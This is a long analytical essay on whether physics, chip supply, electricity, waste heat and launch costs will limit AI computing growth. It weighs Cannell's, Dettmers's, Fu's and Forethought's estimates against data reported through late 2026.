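Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase any information. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell's figure of 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre matches real wires at 1 volt, but that energy depends on their voltage and capacitance. At 0.1 volts the same wire would use a hundredth as much, or 1 femtojoule per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's model gives about 10.

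Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also thought the brain was far from the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel notes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick burn far more energy than the limit requires for so simple a message. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert makes a similar point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. Carlsmith puts the cost of a typical spike in the cortex at 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, although that spike may reach thousands of synapses. (Some biology does come close. The machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the minimum.)

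Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy used for every bit and wire into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. His claim is more plausible as one about engineering. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the estimated limit on CMOS efficiency is only 24 times what a chip would need to do it on 20 watts, far less than a million times.

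Even so, Cannell's argument is about the energy used by each synaptic operation. An AI that solved the same problems with fewer operations could beat the brain without better hardware, and his evidence that the brain's methods are near-optimal comes mostly from vision. An AI can also use more power. When a commenter suggested making more GPUs, Cannell answered that this takes time and money, which is true but is not a thermodynamic limit.

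### How much computing does learning take?

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's central figure, a brain that learns for that long does the equivalent of

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 500 times as much. The energy gap is larger. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. Even at the H100's peak FP16 efficiency, Grok 4's training would take about 100 million kilowatt-hours, or 18,000 times as much. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use.

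People seem to become capable adults using far fewer FLOP than it took to train Grok 4, which suggests that much better learning algorithms may exist. An algorithm that closed this gap would let AI developers train a similar model with one five-hundredth of the computation, a bigger gain than moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on AMD's MI455X.

But the size of the gap depends on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is used. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP and the gap shrinks to a factor of five, while at 10¹³ FLOP per second it grows to a factor of 50,000.

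Unlike an untrained AI model, a baby's brain also starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ figure doesn't include that evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify every synapse, so people can't inherit most of what they know. They could still inherit good rules for learning, whereas AI developers have to find such rules by experiment.

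A large language model also learns dozens of languages and more facts than any person knows, so some of the extra computing goes toward breadth. Cannell estimates that a person encounters about 10 billion words by age 64, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on roughly 100 billion. Including everything they see, however, a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits, a thousand times as much as GPT-3's text. People can also choose what to look at next and try things out, which probably makes each bit more useful.

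An algorithm that works well in a brain might run badly on a GPU. Synapses store their own weights and update them in place, whereas a GPU has to fetch each weight from memory and write it back. Copying the brain's way of learning could therefore save many FLOPs but proportionally less time and energy, unless the hardware changed too.

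## Will electricity or chip supply run short before physics does?

Chips are already scarce and data centres are waiting for grid connections, but the best chips are still about two orders of magnitude below the estimated CMOS ceiling. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence isn't statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

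Efficiency gains of about 40 percent a year cover only part of this growth. The electricity that new chips need must rise by a factor of

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 per year

which means doubling every 14 months. The performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so manufacturers must also make about 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip draws about 14 percent more power than the year before.

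The largest data centres are growing faster still. The record for power capacity doubles every 10 months and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity doubles every 7 months, or grows 3.3-fold a year.

Money may run short too. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so buying 2.5 times as much each year means spending 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026. If it kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would pass 10 percent of GDP in 2029. However, Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

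### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging that joins them on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025, and the shortage eased within about a year. But Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was in short supply again in September 2026.

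The memory shortage is taking longer to ease. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck during 2025, as the four American designers moved to chips with much more memory. The designers took nearly all the supply in the second half of the year, even though US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. A Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

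Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some of the new capacity will arrive later. SK Hynix is aiming for clean rooms or volume output in 2028 to 2029 at two of its projects, according to IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026).

Logic dies were easier to get because phones and PCs use the same factories, and AI companies could outbid the other customers. Outbidding them works less well as AI's share of the output grows, and Rubin has moved Nvidia's demand to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By September, according to Chen, both the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes were in short supply. A new logic factory usually takes two or three years to build and equip. Even when a factory has spare capacity, the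 finished chips ship about 16 weeks after it makes the logic dies.

### Power and neighbours

The electricity shortage is mostly a shortage of grid connections. Power stations that joined US grids in 2023 had typically applied about five years earlier. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, explains that AI companies have got round this wait by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way.

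If current trends continue, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry averaged in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the country will probably manage, because anyone who can afford the chips can pay well for power. The existing grid also has plenty of spare capacity outside peak hours. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at peak times, the equivalent of switching off for 22 hours a year, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Doing this without disrupting training is difficult, and most companies haven't tried.

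A single frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts of power by the end of the decade, while the largest power station in the US can generate about 7. Developers could spread such a run over several sites, but communication between the sites would add delays.

On-site gas also gives people nearby a reason to object. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines there. Electricity bills are another grievance, though the evidence that data centres raise them is mixed. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices were 76 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. But between 2020 and 2025, several states with the most data centres had smaller price increases than the national average. There is no fixed date by which new construction will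 end these disputes. Developers can pay for grid upgrades, fit pollution controls or build somewhere else, but each option adds cost or delay.

### How much energy is there?

Factories and grid connections can multiply, so the eventual ceiling is the supply of energy. Forethought estimates that AI's energy use could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth. The estimate has two parts:

100 (AI's share of electricity) × 3,000 (total energy capture) = 300,000

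For the first factor, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025 and assumed that this share could rise to between 10 and 30 percent. AI has since used some of that room for growth. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. At full capacity, they would use almost 0.9 percent of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average. That may overstate their consumption, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts all data centres at around 1.5 percent, so AI's share no longer has room to grow a hundredfold. Growth from almost 0.9 percent to Forethought's 10 to 30 percent would be a 12-fold to 35-fold increase.

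The factor of 3,000 is harder to defend. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and

3,000 × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10¹⁶ watts

The economy would be using about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts). The atmosphere absorbs some of that sunlight before it reaches the surface. To supply the economy from the surface, solar panels would have to cover all the land and sea and convert almost two thirds of the light into electricity, about three times the efficiency of ordinary panels.

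If solar panels instead covered a tenth of the land, an area almost the size of Russia, they would generate 5.5 × 10¹⁴ watts, or 28 times all the energy people use now. This assumes sunlight of 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and 20 percent efficiency. If AI took 30 percent of that output, it would have about 5,500 times its present 30 gigawatts. Even this increase, a little under four orders of magnitude, would require an unprecedented construction project.

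Forethought adds nine more orders of magnitude for solar collectors in space that capture the Sun's entire output. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, over six billion times the Earth figure, so nine is, if anything, an underestimate. The engineering is more speculative, since nobody has built even one power station in space.

Exponential growth would reach any of these ceilings surprisingly soon. The table extrapolates AI's power use from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, assuming it grows 1.8-fold a year. It is meant to test that growth rate, not to forecast power use.

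| AI's power use would equal | Watts | Year |
|---|---|---|
| All US electricity | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2030 |
| All the world's electricity | 3.5 × 10¹² | 2034 |
| All the energy people use | 2 × 10¹³ | 2037 |
| Half the sunlight Earth absorbs | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2050 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2089 |

The first three rows use today's totals, which will grow, but more slowly than 1.8-fold a year. The present growth rate therefore can't last much beyond the early 2030s unless the world starts building power stations many times faster, even if chips are still short of their physical limits.

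### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity for heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data or capital. They don't give a growth rate.

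Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, estimate how soon the world will be 1.5 °C hotter than it was before industrialization. They say 0.3 °C of that warming remains. Warming the planet's surface layers by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3 °C would take 1.4 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.2 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C in 6.5 years.

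This calculation does not include AI. The imbalance is mostly solar energy trapped by greenhouse gases, and the countdown is based on it staying at today's level. AI data centres drawing 30 gigawatts release about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ joules a year, or 0.004 percent of the imbalance. All human energy use is about 3 percent of it.

Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present, but they describe a runaway in which it shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. Even the five-year version would require AI to give off an average of 2 × 10¹⁴ watts over that period, which is ten times the power people now use for everything and about 7,000 times the 30 gigawatts. At the current trend of 1.8-fold a year, AI's power use would grow about 18-fold in five years, so the runaway would require growth hundreds of times larger.

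The first paper's longer-term claim holds up better, though only as a conditional. If AI's direct heat grew 1.8-fold a year, it would match Earth's current energy imbalance around 2043. But by then AI would need about 200 times the electricity the world now generates, so power stations would run short first.

The source of the energy also matters. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu treat solar and wind power as safe because they only redirect heat that was arriving anyway. This is nearly right for small amounts, but solar panels are darker than desert sand. If panels covered a tenth of the land and absorbed an extra quarter of the light falling on them compared with the ground before, they could add up to 1.4 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, as much as today's whole energy imbalance. Burning gas causes more warming than its heat alone would, because within a few months the carbon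 dioxide traps more heat than the flame released. For the next decade or two, AI's emissions are a much bigger climate problem than its waste heat.

### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre could operate without drawing on the grid, facing local opposition or heating the Earth. In a suitable orbit, a satellite is in sunlight almost all the time and receives 1,361 watts per square metre, more than five times the average in a sunny desert. It would still need chips, memory and packaging from the same factories as data centres on the ground.

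It would also have to shed all its heat by radiation, since there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

P = 2εσT⁴A

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. At 60 °C (333 kelvin) and an ε of 0.9, each square metre gives off about 1,250 watts. A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt therefore needs

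10⁹ ÷ 1,250 = 800,000 square metres

of radiator, a square with sides of about 900 metres. Heat arriving from the Earth and Sun would increase this somewhat, while running the radiator at 80 °C would cut it by a fifth. The International Space Station's main cooling system can shed about 70 kilowatts, so the data centre would need the equivalent of 14,000 of them.

In March, Zhu and Zhu presented computing in orbit as the obvious long-term solution, with several square kilometres of radiators to shed gigawatts of heat. In April, Zhu and Zhu concluded that poor cooling and the energy needed for launches ruled it out at any meaningful scale. The size of the radiators is a weak reason to rule it out, because the solar panels would be larger. Generating 1 gigawatt at 25 percent efficiency takes almost 3 square kilometres of panels.

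Launch costs are a better objection. If the panels, radiators and computers together weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, a 1-gigawatt site weighs 10,000 tonnes. Launching it at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $15 billion, while five years of electricity on the ground, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs $4.4 billion. Launch prices would have to fall below about $440 per kilogram for the launch to cost less than that electricity. Technicians also could not easily replace failed chips.

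The first orbital data-centre projects have been tests and regulatory applications. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, asked US regulators for permission to put up to a million data-centre satellites in orbit. One gigawatt would power about 550,000 Rubin GPUs if the rest of the satellite used no power.

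## Who expects the limits to stop AI progress, and who does not?

People who agree about the physics of chips can still disagree about what it means for AI. Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argued that computing has almost no room left to improve and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will therefore never arrive. A week later, another computer scientist, Dan Fu, replied that developers leave most of their chips' capacity unused. In March 2025, Forethought had estimated that AI could grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

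Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods that store a model's weights in fewer bits. He does not oppose AI. He says an AI model produced more than 95 percent of the essay's text from his dictation, and a month later he advised people to let AI agents write over 90 percent of their code and text.

### Dettmers's case

The essay starts from the point that computing is physical, so a chip has to bring data together from different places before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have made combining data very efficient but have helped much less with moving it, so memory takes up a growing share of every chip. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on one chip, nearly 300 times what Nvidia's Rubin does in FP4, but no memory could supply data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

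That part of his argument is sound, and it is another description of the memory wall. He also calls the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it has the simplest parts for both jobs, with attention gathering distant information and the other layers processing it locally. He offers no calculation to support this, and the simplest way to do a job isn't always the most efficient.

His next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Physicists, for example, build ever more expensive colliders and learn less from each. New ideas have the same problem, because most of them refine an old idea and can only add so much to it. A simple version of the rule for AI is

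ability = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, b, so steady progress requires computing that keeps multiplying.

Better GPUs used to provide that growth, according to Dettmers, but their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each help only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits that multiply small matrices (Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a unit that fetches data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Better memory and packaging will still help a little, as will better connections between the chips in a rack, though he expects the gains from racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects costs to grow exponentially, and he says scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

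The dates don't quite fit, because Nvidia's V100, from 2017, already had the first three features on his list: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and HBM. The V100 performed about 0.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule, and AMD's MI455X now performs about 3 trillion. A sevenfold gain in nine years is slow by the industry's old standards, but it did not come from those three features.

Dettmers also overstates how much GPUs contributed to past growth. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI computing, and better chips account for about 30 percent. Costs were therefore already growing exponentially when Dettmers wrote. If chips stopped improving but spending kept nearly doubling every year, progress from computing would slow by less than a third. It would slow by more than two thirds if spending levelled off and chips kept improving.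 Developers can't make up much of the difference by training for longer, because the largest runs already take months, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out.

Dettmers's conclusion also depends heavily on his definition of AGI. He requires AGI to do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He expects robots to fall short because data from the physical world cost too much to collect. Factories already have specialised machines, and he thinks most of the remaining jobs, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating.

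Under this definition, AI could surpass people at every kind of desk work and still not count as AGI. The obstacle would be robots and their training data, and the limits of chips would hardly matter. Other people use a much less demanding definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning it is far better at some things than others.

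Dettmers also says that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, have matched the best models with modest resources, and he warns that better software could turn the leading companies' data centres into a liability. If he is right, AI can improve a good deal without more hardware, which is in tension with other parts of his essay.

His own research is evidence for this. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how he raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from roughly 0 to 24 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, without needing a better chip. The first 7 points came from a program that matched the function names the model got wrong to the nearest real ones. Fixing commands that the model had left unclosed raised the score to 14 percent.

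### Fu's reply

Fu is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of Together AI, a company that sells computing. According to Together AI's summary of his answer in *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and chips that generate text often use less than 10 percent. Fu thinks designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain in performance.

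At 20 percent utilisation, perfect software would make training five times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require another doubling, which might come from training in FP4 instead of FP8. Nobody reaches 100 percent utilisation in practice. If developers reached 40 percent, training would be twice as fast, which equals about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Even a fivefold speedup equals only 21 months of growth at that rate.

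The figure for generating text looks more promising, but much of that idle time is spent waiting for memory, and software can only partly shorten the wait. Fu's figures are therefore good evidence against the claim that progress must stop within two years, but weak evidence against the claim that it must stop eventually.

His other argument is that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to produce a model. So better models would have kept arriving for a while even if chips had stopped improving that December. Like his first argument, this means progress could last longer, but it doesn't change where the limit is.

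Fu and Dettmers both have an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Fu has one because Together AI profits when customers believe they can get much more out of GPUs. Dettmers builds small, open models with few GPUs, and he predicts in his essay that such models will do well.

The two debated in January 2026 and agreed more than the titles of their pieces suggest. According to the episode notes for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both thought that what matters is how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it. Fu said that AI agents could already help with even the hardest programming in his field, writing the low-level code that runs on GPUs. Better GPU code raises utilisation, so AI may help to use the spare capacity that Fu described.

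### What happened in 2026

In December 2025 Dettmers suspected that Google's Gemini marked the start of a plateau. He probably meant Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its score as 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 20 points higher in a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

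The plateau did not come. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up, with the best score rising almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that new methods contributed as well as more computing.

Fable 5.2's reported results also count against the claim that ideas are running out. Dettmers quotes a leading physicist who told him that all theoretical work in physics is now either minor refinement or made-up problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's last theorem into a form that a computer can check. The new 3SUM algorithm is a more mixed example because it broke a decades-old barrier, but only by a tiny margin.

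The index doesn't contradict the rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. Computing grew exponentially over the same year, and the best models are expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model, run at its highest setting, first on the firm's own index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. The model cost $26.54 per task, more than any other model compared, and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Mowshowitz finds it no better for most everyday purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company. However, Anthropic charges less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for the previous version.

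A model can set a record score without matching a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Dettmers was partly right about chips. The easy gains in arithmetic are nearly over, but early Rubin systems still did over five times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell on one language model, partly because of faster memory. Dettmers had allowed for better memory and racks but expected little from them. If computing per dollar has doubled every two and a half years, as Epoch AI estimates, a dollar now buys about nine times as much computing as in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a peak that year.

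A chip shortage made renting an H100 much more expensive in early 2026. These three-year-old chips would not have gained value if new ones had been plentiful, so the price increase does not show that computing has stopped getting cheaper.

Dettmers predicted that scaling would end by late 2027 at the latest, which is still a year away. By coincidence, data movement may also start to slow the largest training runs around then. This slowdown would only make larger runs more wasteful, whereas Dettmers expects further scaling to become physically infeasible.

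### How much room is left?

Forethought uses effective compute to measure how much room for AI progress remains. This measure treats better software and more hardware as interchangeable. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold, as if the developer had bought ten times as many chips.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | What sets the limit |
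|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | How much more efficiently an AI could learn |
| Chip technology | 2 to 6 | The CMOS ceiling, or the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, on Earth | 5 | The energy people could capture |

The total is 19 to 23. Forethought expects AI to speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips and eventually building them with robots. In the simplest models of this process, progress becomes infinite, which is impossible, so Forethought estimated where it would have to stop. Dettmers thinks the process would fizzle out much earlier, because even a very intelligent AI would need exponential resources for each further improvement. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit.

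#### The software estimate

The software figure has two parts:

1. A person learns for a lifetime on about 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought supposed that training GPT-6, OpenAI's next-but-one major model at the time, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, people learn 10⁵ times as efficiently.
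2. The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they study is poorly chosen, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Two of Forethought's researchers, Davidson and Houlden, put the room for improvement here at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

Adding them gives 5 + (4 to 10) = 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint.

Most of this is guesswork, and Forethought calls it a rough note. Across Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power, the first part varies from 3 to 7 orders of magnitude and the total from 7 to 17. Grok 4's training used only 2.7 orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, so starting from Grok 4 instead of an imagined GPT-6 gives a total of about 7 to 13. The second part is not based on any measurement.

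The estimates for hardware are firmer because they are based on physical quantities. The amount of sunlight reaching the Earth is known to within a few percent, though it is hard to say how much people will ever capture. No comparable law gives the minimum number of operations a machine needs to learn physics or French. Some minimum must exist, since a computer with a given memory can hold only finitely many programs, but the number of programs is far too large to be informative. As with 3SUM, the best known method may not be close to the best possible one.

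The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines AI that eventually speeds up AI research a millionfold. That seems far above the maximum pace estimated by Forethought's researchers, which is about 100 times the recent one. Software has been raising effective compute roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take 25 years. It would take three months at 100 times that pace, and 13 minutes at a million times.

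The two figures can't be measuring quite the same thing, because nobody could train even one large model in 13 minutes. Part of the gap probably comes from the AI Futures Project's baseline, which is what human researchers would achieve without AI at the same stage. Once the easier discoveries are gone, researchers without AI would make almost no progress, so AI could be a million times faster than they would be without being a million times faster than research is today. The project's figure also measures the speed of progress, so a higher figure doesn't imply that software has more room to improve.

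### How long could growth last?

If computing grows by a factor g each year, n orders of magnitude last

n ÷ log₁₀ g years

For growth of 2.5-fold a year, log₁₀ g is 0.398. Forethought's estimates for hardware total 7 orders of magnitude if chips stop at the CMOS ceiling (2 + 5) and 11 if they approach the Landauer limit (6 + 5). The first row of the table uses a more cautious estimate, which combines the CMOS ceiling with solar panels on a tenth of the world's land and assumes AI takes 30 percent of their output.

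| Hardware growth left | Years at 1.5-fold | Years at 2.5-fold | Years at 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 orders of magnitude | 32 | 14 | 11 |
| 7 orders of magnitude | 40 | 18 | 14 |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 62 | 28 | 21 |

At the present rate, room for another 10,000-fold improvement postpones the end of progress by only ten years, so it matters less than one might think whether the Landauer limit is 6,000 or 3 million times better than today's chips.

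Growth would slow before these dates because energy use would reach its limit before efficiency does. At 1.4-fold a year, efficiency would take 41 years to gain six orders of magnitude, while energy use, at 1.8-fold a year, would take only 20 years to gain five. In the most generous case, 2.5-fold annual growth would last about 20 years, then drop to 1.4-fold as only chips continued to improve. Even that would require building power stations and solar panels far faster than the world ever has.

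### A limit on growth or a limit on ability?

Optimists also expect growth to slow. *The case for AGI by 2030* expects AGI soon, but says that investment in computing and research can't keep rising at current rates much beyond 2030. Dettmers puts the end of that growth in 2027. The two sides disagree much less about when current growth will end than about how capable AI will be by then.

AI would keep its existing abilities even if computing capacity stopped growing. If the world's AI data centres stayed at 30 gigawatts, their capacity in late 2025, and were filled with Rubin GPUs using 2,500 watts each, including cooling and networking, they would hold 12 million GPUs. Together, these could perform about 2 × 10²³ FP8 operations per second. By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, that equals 200 million brains, though his range of estimates gives anywhere from 2 million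 to 20 billion. Whether the chips could do close to the work of 200 million people would depend on the software.

Software could keep improving too. If hardware now multiplies effective compute by 2.5 each year and software multiplies it by three, freezing the hardware would remove a little under half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The loss would probably be larger in practice, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, and bigger experiments need more chips.

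A limit on ability would be a task that no amount of computing could achieve, such as solving the halting problem. Dettmers's premises about chips are all about growth and cost. To conclude that "AGI will never happen", he also needs AI to be well short of human ability when growth slows, and to stay there. His claim that the transformer is nearly optimal would support this if it were true. He otherwise relies on his definition of AGI, which includes doing laundry and factory jobs.

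Cost connects the two kinds of limit, because an ability that takes too much hardware is of little use. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that human-level AI could probably run on one high-end gaming PC, but it also considers what would change if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $2,500 an hour for 10,000 GPUs drawing 2,500 watts each, and 10 cents an hour for a gaming PC drawing 1,000 watts.
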